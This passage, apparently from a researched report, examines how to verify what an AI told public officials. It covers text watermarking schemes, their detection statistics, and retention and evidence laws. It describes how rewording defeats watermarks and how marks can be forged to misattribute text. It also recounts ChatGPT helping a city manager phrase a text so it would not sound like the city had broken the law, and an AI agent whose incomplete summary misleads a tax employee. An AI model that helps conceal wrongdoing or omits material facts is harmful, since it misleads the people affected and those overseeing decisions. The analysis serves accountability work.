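z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of chance variation. With γ at 0.25, two texts with the same share of green tokens get very different scores:

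| Text | Tokens | Green | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 200 | 90 | 50 | 6.5 |
| Short recommendation | 40 | 18 | 10 | 2.9 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. The briefing passes easily and the bridge recommendation fails, although 45% of the tokens in each are green. At that share, a text needs more than 75 tokens to pass, and the recommendation has about 35.

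Lowering the threshold would detect more short watermarked texts but also flag more unmarked ones. By the usual approximation, about one in 570 unmarked 40-token texts would score 2.9 or more, but an exact calculation gives about one in 215. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that detection by z-score produces more false positives than expected.

Predictable text is also hard to mark. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, but according to *BiMark* (2025), the rate of missed texts depends on the text's entropy (unpredictability). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*: after "Principia", only one next word is right, so the watermark has no alternative to favour. A stricter green-list method bans red tokens and can flag any marked text of 16 tokens or more, but it would also ban "Mathematica"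 whenever that word was red. The road names, weight limits and legal phrases in a bridge briefing leave equally little choice.

### Changing the advice without losing the mark

Suppose the council has a 200-token version of the bridge advice, with 90 green tokens, and someone changes "open" to "closed". The replacement may be red where the original was green, and the next token may also turn red because its green list depends on the word before it. The change affects no other token. In the worst case the green count falls from 90 to 88 and z falls from 6.5 to 6.2, still far above the threshold.

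Deleting a "not" leaves z at about 6.3 or higher. Even replacing any seven words with other single-token words would leave z at 4.2 or higher.

Adding text doesn't remove the mark either. If the council appended an invented 40-token paragraph, about 10 of its tokens would be green by chance, and z for the whole text would be about 6.0. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), detection depends on whether a text contains a long enough stretch that is close to the marked model's output. The detector's single score for the briefing doesn't show that someone else wrote the last paragraph.

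A digital signature fails if a single character changes, but a watermark can survive edits, so it can't authenticate a statement in the same way. Providers watermark text so that others can recognise it as AI-generated, and the mark has to survive small corrections to do that. In a study of marking methods, the European Commission (2026) set out five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Robustness includes resilience to editing and reliability includes how hard a mark is to forge, but none of the five covers whether a mark reveals an edit.

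### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in Nature in 2024. The software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them, instead of raising the scores of green words. For each round, it uses the key and the preceding few tokens to assign every word a random-looking 0 or 1. The word with the higher number wins its match, and the software breaks ties at random.

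With four candidates after "Keep the bridge", a tournament might go like this:

| Match | Candidates | Their numbers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first pair | open, open | 0, 0 | open |
| Round 1, second pair | closed, open | 1, 0 | closed |
| Round 2 | open, closed | 1, 0 | open |

The detector later recomputes the numbers for the words in the text, and it doesn't need the losing candidates to do this. In unmarked text about half the numbers should be 1s, but words that won their tournaments have more 1s.

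The tournament favours no word when averaged over all possible keys. Take a single round in which "open" has a probability of 70% and "closed" has 30%. If the key gives "closed" a 1 and "open" a 0, "open" wins only if both candidates are "open", which happens 49% of the time (0.7²). If the numbers are the other way round, "open" wins unless both candidates are "closed", so it wins 91% of the time. If the numbers are equal, it wins 70% of the time. The average is 70%, the same as without a watermark.

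A particular key can still make some words more likely, though, and it favors the same words whenever the same few words come before them. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words could completely determine the next word, which made repeated answers less varied, according to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report. If an auditor repeats a question to find out what a model usually advises, twenty matching answers about the bridge might then reflect one key instead of consistent advice. A watermark that Mistral described in December 2026, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, reduces this problem by secretly choosing one of several sets of keys for each request. The auditor should therefore ask the provider how its watermark treats repeated questions.

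Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference, according to a guide from Vappingo. Anthropic adds that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother readers, but much weaker evidence about whether it changed any particular recommendation, because a user might be equally happy with "open" and "closed".

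### Which models mark their text

*Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google DeepMind's October 2024 statement that, to its knowledge, Gemini's was the first text watermark used at scale. A year later, Google was still the exception. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark at Anthropic and noted that OpenAI had developed one but was still exploring alternatives. OpenAI's concerns included tampering and possible stigma for people who don't write in their first language. New EU rules on marking AI text changed the situation in 2026.

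| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of November 2025 |
| Anthropic | Text from 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, including media, fact-checkers and regulators, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, under a rollout announced in October, and text from API customers who switch the watermark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

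Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026) describes the method and its rollout in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. A council outside the EU that uses ChatGPT would get unmarked text by default. A council that builds its own tool on an older Claude model might also get unmarked text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of the 19 models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain sampling settings.

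Most people can't check for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). A newspaper covering the bridge could apply for access, but a resident living beside it probably couldn't get any. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user, the prompt or the conversation, so even an approved researcher couldn't use it to learn what the council had asked.

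Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a provider is marking its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test that works without the watermark's key. In the test, a model copies a short text and then chooses one of four words, to see whether the copied text shifts the choice as a watermark would. None of the test's ten initial versions found a watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic says has one.

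A redesigned test did find a large shift in that model's choices: 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But the marked model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around particular texts, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model with no watermark also produced a shift of 0.59. Anthropic later listed the two comparison models as marked, and one of them then showed a shift about as large as the first model's, with no refusals. This is the best evidence, and it suggests that the watermark is real, but a journalist could hardly repeat such an experiment for every disputed quotation.

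### Rewording and false attribution

Changing one word barely affects a watermark, but rewording the whole text can destroy it. OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. In psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rijo reports that the detector did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less freedom in word choice.

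OpenAI also replaced some of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms, with these results, as 樊 reports:

| Words replaced | Watermark found |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

A watermark in the wording does almost the reverse of what a verifier needs when checking a reported recommendation. An honest press officer who puts the model's advice into plainer English may lose the watermark, while a leader who reverses the advice by changing "open" to "closed" keeps it.

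The lack of a watermark is weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't write a passage. Suppose a journalist thinks it equally likely that ChatGPT or a council officer wrote a 200-token passage, and knows that the council's version of ChatGPT watermarks its text. Finding a watermark raises the probability that ChatGPT was involved from 50% to about 99%. Finding none lowers it to about 17%. But if the council had replaced a quarter of the words in a 400-token answer, finding no watermark would lower the probability only to 46%.

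Newer methods may do better on short texts. Mistral reports that its detector found 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts. Comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain did worse in its tests. But in OpenAI's tests, textGrain matched or beat the other methods tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company's method did well in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be more useful. Mistral's detector avoids the imprecision of the z-score because it computes a cautious upper limit on the chance of a false alarm, and a proof-checking program has verified the method's guarantees.

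The opposite failure is false attribution, in which a detector attributes a text or recommendation to a model that didn't produce it. This sometimes happens by chance. If a newsroom checked 10,000 briefings written by people, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100, and one with a 0.1% rate would flag about 10. Those error rates may be acceptable for a first search through an archive, but not for accusing a particular official.

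Ordinary editing can also leave a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases that people drafted and Claude merely cleaned up could carry its watermark. Anthropic says that a light proofread usually changes too few words to leave a detectable mark, but Claude chooses every word of a translation. If an engineer wrote the bridge advice in German and Claude translated it into English, the English text would have a full watermark, although the recommendation was entirely the engineer's. The detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited.

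Finally, someone may forge a watermark, for instance to blame a company's model for dangerous advice. The false-positive rates above don't measure this risk, because they cover text written without knowledge of the key or of marked examples. A forger may have studied the provider's marked output or a detector's verdicts. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) concludes that most existing schemes offer little protection against such forgeries. It adds that even honest writers may drift towards a model's marked wording as AI text becomes more common.

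A watermark is still useful as a lead. If the council denies using AI for a ten-page bridge report and the detector finds a strong watermark, a journalist has good reason to ask for the prompts and the original answer. A watermark could also help reveal that the text came from a different model than the one named. If the leader attributes a long word-for-word quotation to Claude but only OpenAI's detector finds a watermark, the attribution is probably wrong. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told 樊 that a watermark can help trace a text but can't establish how much of it AI wrote. OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

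### Hiding a signature in the wording

Lin and colleagues propose a watermark that would be much harder to forge. It hides a digital signature in the model's choice of words, so that nobody without the provider's secret key could mark a text far from anything the model had written. For a long answer about the bridge, it would work like this:

1. The software divides the answer into blocks of equal length. The model writes the first block normally.
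2. The provider's software signs the first block.
3. The model writes the second block, and the software steers its word choices so that they encode the first block's signature.
4. The third block encodes the second block's signature, and so on to the end.

A journalist's software would extract the signature from the second block and check it against the first. In the public-key version, anyone could run this check without being able to create new watermarks, so journalists wouldn't have to apply to the provider for access.

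Earlier researchers had hidden ordinary signatures in generated text. Their method prevents forgery, but the check fails if even one bit of the signed block changes. Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one, which still works after small changes. It uses a special hash that, unlike an ordinary one, lets software compare two of its outputs, called fingerprints, and tell whether the texts differ in more than a set share of positions. The provider signs a block's fingerprint, then hides both the fingerprint and the signature in the next block. The journalist's software checks that the signature is valid and that the council's text is close enough to match the fingerprint.

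The scheme tolerates only substitutions. Swapping one word for another of the same length changes a few positions, but inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the rest of that block no longer lines up with the original. The software can search for intact blocks elsewhere in the text, but it needs at least two in a row. If it finds them, the result applies only to that stretch, and the council could have rewritten the rest.

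The final block has weaker protection because no later block holds its signature. A successful check guarantees that every block except the last is close to what the model wrote. In a long answer about the bridge, the last block could contain a warning that the model wasn't given the load calculations.

The more edits a watermark is designed to survive, the less useful it is for detecting them. Suppose a scheme tolerates changes to 5% of a 600-token block. The council could replace about 30 tokens and the text would still pass, but changing "open" to "closed" takes only one. If the provider tightened the limit until that one word caused a failure, a corrected spelling would cause one too, because the software counts changed positions regardless of whether the meaning changes.

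Lin and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they call recovery. Their hash contains enough information for the software to find exactly where the council's text differs from the original, as long as the differences stay within the limit. The software could then reconstruct the original wording of every block but the last, as well as accept or reject the text. The journalist would see that the model wrote "today" where the council has "soon", and could judge whether the change was a correction or a distortion. Lin and colleagues include recovery because they doubt that any single measure of closeness can settle every question about who is responsible for a text.

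All this requires a lot of text and freedom in the choice of words. If the next word is nearly certain, the software can't use it to hide anything, so the guarantee that a mark survives edits applies only to models with sufficiently unpredictable output. Each block also has to be much longer than the signature it hides. An Ed25519 signature, the type used in AEX and AIRP, has 512 bits. Even if every token could hide one bit, a block would need 512 tokens for the signature, plus more for the fingerprint, which grows with the length of the block. Two such blocks would take more than 1,000 tokens, about 29 times the length of the bridge answer.

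Lin and colleagues prove their guarantees mathematically and report no experiments on real models. Nobody yet knows how large the blocks would have to be in practice, or how often ordinary editing would break them.

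## What do existing laws require to be kept?

Signatures, logs and watermarks are useful only if somebody still has the text to check. Unless a law makes the council keep the bridge answer, the council can delete it the day after its leader quotes it. A law can require an organisation to keep an AI's answer, to disclose it, or to prove that a reported version is genuine. Most existing laws require only that the answer be kept or disclosed, and few legislators had misquoted AI in mind. California's law on police reports comes closest to addressing this problem.

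### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, made by the police supplier Axon, writes a first version of a police report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer edits it, signs a statement that it is accurate and copies it into the agency's records. A July 2025 investigation by the digital rights group EFF, based on documents from police agencies, found that Draft One saved neither its original draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

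If a report says that a driver made a threatening gesture, the driver's lawyer would want to know whether the officer saw the gesture or the software inferred it from the audio. Without the software's draft, the lawyer must rely on the officer's memory, and an officer who invented the gesture could blame the software. Software does make such inferences. *SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes testimony that a medical system recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard.

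Axon chose not to keep the drafts. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said this was "by design" because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of a company's software and an officer. EFF's distinction seems right, since a reader of the final report can't tell which of the two wrote a disputed sentence.

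Some agencies couldn't list the reports their officers had written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, because it required each such report to include a sentence saying that officers had used the tool.

California's governor signed a law on these reports, SB 524, in October 2025. EFF noted at the time that police couldn't comply using Draft One as it then worked, unless officers saved the drafts themselves. The law added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code, and its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires each police agency to do four things when AI writes all or part of an official report:

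- name every AI program used and state in the report that AI helped to write it
- have the officer sign the report to confirm that its facts are true
- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report
- keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying who used the AI and any footage it drew on

The enacted text of SB 524 requires agencies to keep only the first draft, which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Its audit trail requirement doesn't mention edits. Summaries of the law disagree about which drafts must be kept. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* says that agencies must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must show who made edits. An early version of the bill, published by LegiPlex (2025), did require all drafts. An agency that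 followed the law firm's summary would keep more than the law requires, which would give a court more to compare.

### What Axon now saves

Axon has since added a feature for keeping drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (18 May 2026) explains that the feature is off by default so that agencies can update their policies before they start storing drafts. A California agency that leaves it off must save the first draft another way to comply with the law.

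| Material | What the agency has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Details the officer typed or dictated before the draft | Only a note that the officer added some |
| AI's original draft | The full text, if the feature is on |
| Versions the officer edited | Nothing until the final report |
| Final report | The full text |

The first row is the biggest gap. Before Draft One writes a draft, it invites the officer to add details the camera missed, then includes them in the text. If the officer types that the driver reached under the seat, that sentence can appear in both the AI's draft and the final report. A lawyer comparing the two would find no change and might conclude that the software had taken the detail from the audio. The lawyer could listen to the recording, and the audit trail would show that the officer had added something, but not what. This is much like publishing the AI's advice on the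 bridge without the prompt. The law doesn't require agencies to keep what the officer typed, so Axon's design appears to comply on this point.

Another gap arises because an officer who dislikes a draft can discard it, add details and generate another. Read strictly, the law requires the agency to keep the discarded draft because it was the first one created. Axon's guide describes the saved draft as the version the officer reviews before inserting it into the report, but doesn't describe what happens to discarded drafts. If the agency keeps only the accepted draft, nobody can compare it with the rejected ones.

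An agency can also lose drafts through its settings. One option deletes a draft when the agency deletes the related footage, which may happen years before it deletes the report. Axon advises agencies that must keep reports longer than footage not to use this option. In Axon's own records system, if an agency blacks out part of a narrative when sealing part of a case, the system deletes the whole original draft. An agency that wants to keep the draft has to download it first.

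Section 13663 sets no penalty and gives defendants no right to see the draft, so they have to rely on other laws to get it. It also doesn't require a signature on the draft or a copy outside the agency's control, so the draft has the same weakness as any log that an operator keeps about itself. Its definition of AI covers tools that work from camera recordings or dictated reports, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that an officer types notes into.

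### When a chatbot's answer becomes a federal record

The Federal Records Act gives US federal agencies a much broader duty to keep records of their decisions. The National Archives, which oversees those records, explained how the Act applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026. Under the Act, information counts as a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation" as evidence of what the agency did or because it is informative.

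Suppose a federal agency owns the cracked bridge, and one of its engineers asks ChatGPT about it. Whether the answer is a record depends on what the engineer does next.

| What happens to the answer | Is it a record? |
|---|---|
| The engineer never uses it | Probably not |
| The engineer keeps it only as a personal reminder | Probably not |
| The engineer saves it in the agency's system and the agency uses it | Probably |
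| The agency acts on it but leaves it in ChatGPT | Unclear |

The last row matters most for checking a reported recommendation. According to the National Archives, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" an answer that is only on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. It usually has to download or capture the text in its own system first. But the guidance also lists relying on a text to make a decision as a reason to treat it as a record. An official who closes the bridge and announces that the AI advised it has relied on the answer, so the agency should keep it. Since each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, another agency could reach the opposite conclusion about the same exchange.

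Under the guidance, a log of everything employees do in an AI system isn't a federal record just because an agency keeps it. The log becomes one if, for example, the agency's security staff copy it to investigate an employee. By then the agency may already have deleted the part that an outsider needs, since it can dispose of non-record material without the Archives' approval.

Agencies may not have to keep an AI's answer for long, even if it counts as a record. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the engineer turns the AI's four sentences into a briefing, the agency might treat the answer as intermediary and delete it when the briefing is finished. A verifier would then have the briefing but not the answer it summarised. Agencies may also destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days,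 once they no longer need them.

The Archives has a reasonable case for letting agencies discard some chatbot exchanges. Agencies have never had to keep all their staff's rough notes and uncirculated drafts. Questions that someone asks a chatbot while exploring a topic, before writing about something else, are much the same kind of material. The comparison is weaker when an official cites an AI's advice as a reason for a decision, because the public then needs the AI's words to judge the official's account.

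Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) criticised the guidance in their *Just Security* article *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warning that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they don't create records of their exchanges with AI. Marcum (2026) wrote in a social media post that the rule covers prompts only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and that the public apparently had no chance to comment on it.

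Other public bodies have set stricter rules. Under U.S. Army (2025) guidance, owners of AI systems are to capture and manage the records those systems generate, including records of all user interactions and prompts. North Carolina officials generally can't destroy AI-generated records or the prompts behind them except on an approved schedule, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Both rules make it more likely that a verifier will have a record to compare with a quoted answer, though they don't prove that the answer is genuine.

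### Chatbot exchanges at the White House

According to press reports, Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, while meeting Musk in the Oval Office. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in the Korea Times, notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

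On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about these reports and asked whether he had sought Grok's advice on official business (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They also argued that the law requires the White House to preserve any official prompts and the answers to them, regardless of the chatbot.

They relied on the Presidential Records Act, which covers documents that the president, close staff and advisers create or receive in the course of official duties, and makes them the property of the United States. The president's office creates a typed prompt and receives the reply, so the argument that the Act covers both looks strong. The definition the letter quotes also lacks the Federal Records Act's second test, that a text be worth preserving.

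A spoken conversation leaves a document only if a person or software records or transcribes it. If Trump used Musk's phone or account, Musk or xAI may have the only transcript. The law requires White House staff who send official messages from private accounts to copy them to an official account within 20 days. But it defines those messages as communication between individuals, which probably excludes conversations with a chatbot.

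In spring 2026 the Justice Department issued a memorandum declaring the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and historians and a watchdog group sued, as the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act* reports. On 20 May a federal judge ordered administration officials to follow the Act and preserve text messages about their work, including those on the messaging app Signal. CREW, one of the groups that had asked for the order, announced it in a press release, *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The release does not mention chatbots, but a chatbot exchange could fall under the Act for the same reason as a text message.

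The administration defended its position on appeal. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes judges pressing the administration's lawyer on where a president's power over official documents would end. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a private briefing by 11 November on Trump's use of AI and the handling of chatbot records. The only reported answer came from an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the administration preserves all records the law requires. That doesn't settle whether the White House thinks the law covers chatbots. On 20 November News Made Clear (2026) reported, in *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands*, that the administration challenged the authority behind Raskin's wider preservation requests. Democrats will have more leverage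 once they control Congress, because a committee majority can issue subpoenas.

Even if the records were preserved, the public couldn't use them to check the story soon. People generally can't request presidential records until five years after an administration ends, and a president can restrict some of them, including confidential advice, for up to twelve years.

### Asking for an official's chats

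People can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain the actual words much sooner. In Britain, a journalist used one to get ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then the science and technology minister. According to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, Kyle had asked the chatbot to draft a speech, explain complex policy and suggest podcasts to appear on. The government released the material because Kyle had used an official device.

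This went further than the German digital ministry's reply to AlgorithmWatch that its minister hadn't used chatbots in his official role. But Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to information a public body still holds. The Act makes it an offence to destroy information to avoid a request, but it doesn't require a minister to save a chat in case somebody asks for it later.

American states have released similar material. Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) quotes an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg about reporters in Washington state who obtained city officials' ChatGPT conversations. The reporters had both the ChatGPT output and a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham asked the state for money for a Native American tribe, so they could establish that half of the letter was word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas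 transport department also released many of its employees' conversations.

Other bodies have refused to release chat records. The US housing department cited a legal exemption that protects internal discussion before a decision, and Colorado Springs used a similar argument to withhold its mayor's chats. Zansberg thinks public-records laws should generally cover chats about public business, but as of September 2026 no court had published a decision on the question. In *Public Records Act Meets AI*, Choi (2026) expected the issue to be tested soon in California.

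An official who says publicly that the AI recommended something has a weaker case for keeping the discussion secret, because they have already disclosed part of it. They might still have a good reason to withhold a resident's details or unrelated questions, but a partial release could also hide other runs of the model.

### The EU's logging and marking duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on keeping logs and on marking text. The logging rules apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives certain public benefits.

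| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever develops the system | Make it record events automatically |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The operator | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 50 | The provider | Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it |
| 50 | The operator | Tell readers that AI generated certain published texts |

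The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, which helps explain why several companies introduced text watermarks that autumn.

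Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot that a council asks about a bridge probably isn't high-risk. A system built to decide when bridges should close might be, because the Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system, but for most of them it doesn't specify that the log must contain the prompt or the answer. A log that recorded only "assessment completed at 14:05" could show when the system ran, but not that it recommended a lorry ban.

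Six months is also short. If an inquiry opened two years after the bridge advice, both the provider and the council could have lawfully deleted their logs, unless another law required them to keep the logs longer. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European equivalent of the Minab strike.

Article 50 covers far more systems, including general chatbots, but it requires disclosing only that AI generated the text. A watermark can meet this requirement and still be detectable after someone changes "open" to "closed". Operators must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Such text would probably include a council's briefing on a bridge, but the council doesn't have to mention AI if a press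 officer checks the briefing and the council takes editorial responsibility for it.

### Who has to keep, disclose or prove

None of these laws makes an official prove that a reported answer is genuine before repeating it in public.

| Law | What someone must keep | What others can learn | Misreports it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code 13663 | First AI draft and an audit trail | That AI helped to write the report | Slanted input, repeated runs, a substituted model |
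| Federal Records Act | Exchanges that count as records | The text, on request, unless exempt | Any kind, if the answer stays on the provider's site |
| Presidential Records Act | Official documents | The text, usually years later | Any kind, until release |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Nothing new | The text the public body still holds, unless exempt | Anything in deleted chats |
| EU AI Act, logging | Events, for six months | Whatever regulators find in the log | Alteration and omission, if the log lacks the answer |
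| EU AI Act, marking | Nothing | That AI probably generated the text | Nearly all, since the mark doesn't preserve the answer |

These duties can still expose misreporting when they overlap. Suppose a federal official quotes an AI's advice on a bridge and the agency has saved the whole exchange. A journalist who obtains the exchange can compare it with the quote and find an altered word or an omitted condition, but probably can't tell whether a different model was substituted.

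### Showing a court what the AI said

Proof of what an AI said is needed when somebody relies on its answer in court. Suppose a lorry falls through the bridge, and the driver's family sues the bridge's owner in a US federal court. The family says the AI had advised banning lorries, and the owner denies it.

The family first has to authenticate its copy of the answer. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the copy is what the family says it is. An employee who saw the answer on screen could testify to that. This standard is fairly easy to meet, and the owner can still argue to the jury that the copy is false.

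Two rules in force since December 2017 let a written certificate replace the witness at this stage. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. An engineer at the AI provider could certify how its system stores each exchange and that this record came from that system, without vouching for the model's opinion of the crack.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file if a qualified person certifies that they checked the copy by a process of digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. Matching hashes would show that the family's copy is identical to the file on the owner's server, but not that the file matches what the AI said, so the family should also ask the provider for its own record.

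Under either rule, the family must give the owner notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The owner can then challenge them, for instance by showing that the certificate describes a different version of the software. A certificate doesn't make the record admissible for every purpose, because the judge may still exclude it on other grounds.

Other rules of evidence deal with misquotation more directly. Rule 1002 generally requires the original of a document to prove its contents, and an accurate printout counts as an original of an electronic file. So an official's memory of the AI's answer normally wouldn't be enough, unless the record had been lost and the party relying on that memory hadn't lost it in bad faith. Rule 106 deals with partial quotation. If the owner introduced only "Keep the bridge open to cars for now", the family could insist that the jury also hear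 about the lorry ban, because fairness requires considering the two together.

Courts can also order a party to disclose repeated runs. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a case in which one side planned to use an AI-driven investigation as evidence. The court ordered that side to hand over every prompt and output from the investigation, including unsuccessful attempts. It reasoned that a party that supplies the numerator must let the other side "discover the denominator". For the bridge, the numerator might be two answers that favoured keeping it open, and the denominator all 20 runs. Such an order is a stronger remedy for selective reporting than any of the record-keeping laws offer, but it depends on a lawsuit and on the other 18 answers still existing.

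The federal judiciary is also considering new rules for AI evidence. Its advisory committee drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes but held it back from publication. The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, with comments open until February 2026. Rule 707 is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, if the same opinion from a person would require an expert. The output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods, though simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would therefore test whether the AI's advice was reliable, while existing rules would still govern how to prove that the AI gave it. Rule 707 could apply if the family used the AI's answer to prove that the bridge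 was unsafe for lorries. It probably wouldn't apply if the family used the answer only to show that the owner was warned, because they would need to prove only that the AI gave the warning and that the owner saw it.

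## What would a rule requiring proof have to say?

A lawmaker who wants officials to prove what an AI told them must first decide when the duty begins. It could begin whenever an official uses an AI for public business, or only when an official cites the AI's advice.

A rule that required proof only when an official cites a chatbot would miss any use that officials never mention. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes chat logs from Kingsland, Georgia, that the publication Transformer obtained. After the city passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing, its manager asked ChatGPT to reword a text "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". ChatGPT had also written most of the ordinance.

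Requiring full proof for every use of AI would go too far, because staff also use chatbots for minor tasks such as shortening emails. A two-stage duty is more practical. The council would have to keep the exchange for a short time whenever it used an AI for a significant decision, and it would have to prove what the AI said if it cited the AI.

The short period has to be longer than the usual time between asking a model for advice and citing it. Under a U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) policy, the department keeps prompts and answers for seven days and then deletes them automatically. Staff must move anything that counts as a record into another system. If the council had the same policy and its leader first quoted the bridge advice on the eighth day, the duty to prove the quote might begin just after the evidence had been deleted. Ninety days would probably be enough for a decision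 about a bridge, but a pension reform can take years.

The rule should count denials as citations too, because a council that insists no AI ever advised a lorry ban is making a claim about what an AI said.

### Which decisions and which records

The bridge is an obvious candidate because people could die. Decisions about individuals can also do great harm, with less publicity. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients, and a Royal Commission found the method unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research attributing the scheme's failure to the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation. The paper proposes registering AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A record of each act would then identify the responsible person, the legal authority and the version of the rules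 in force. Robodebt didn't depend on a chatbot, so it makes sense to define the rule's scope by a decision's effect on people, whatever software is involved.

A pilot at the US tax agency, the IRS, raises the question of which records to keep. An IRS official said on 13 November 2026 that the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. The agent would summarise the pages a taxpayer sends in, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. In Contestability's research note *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), Kerry Thornhill imagines a taxpayer who explains that she has moved house and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary mentions only that she provided address documents. The employee reads nothing else and keeps her return on hold.

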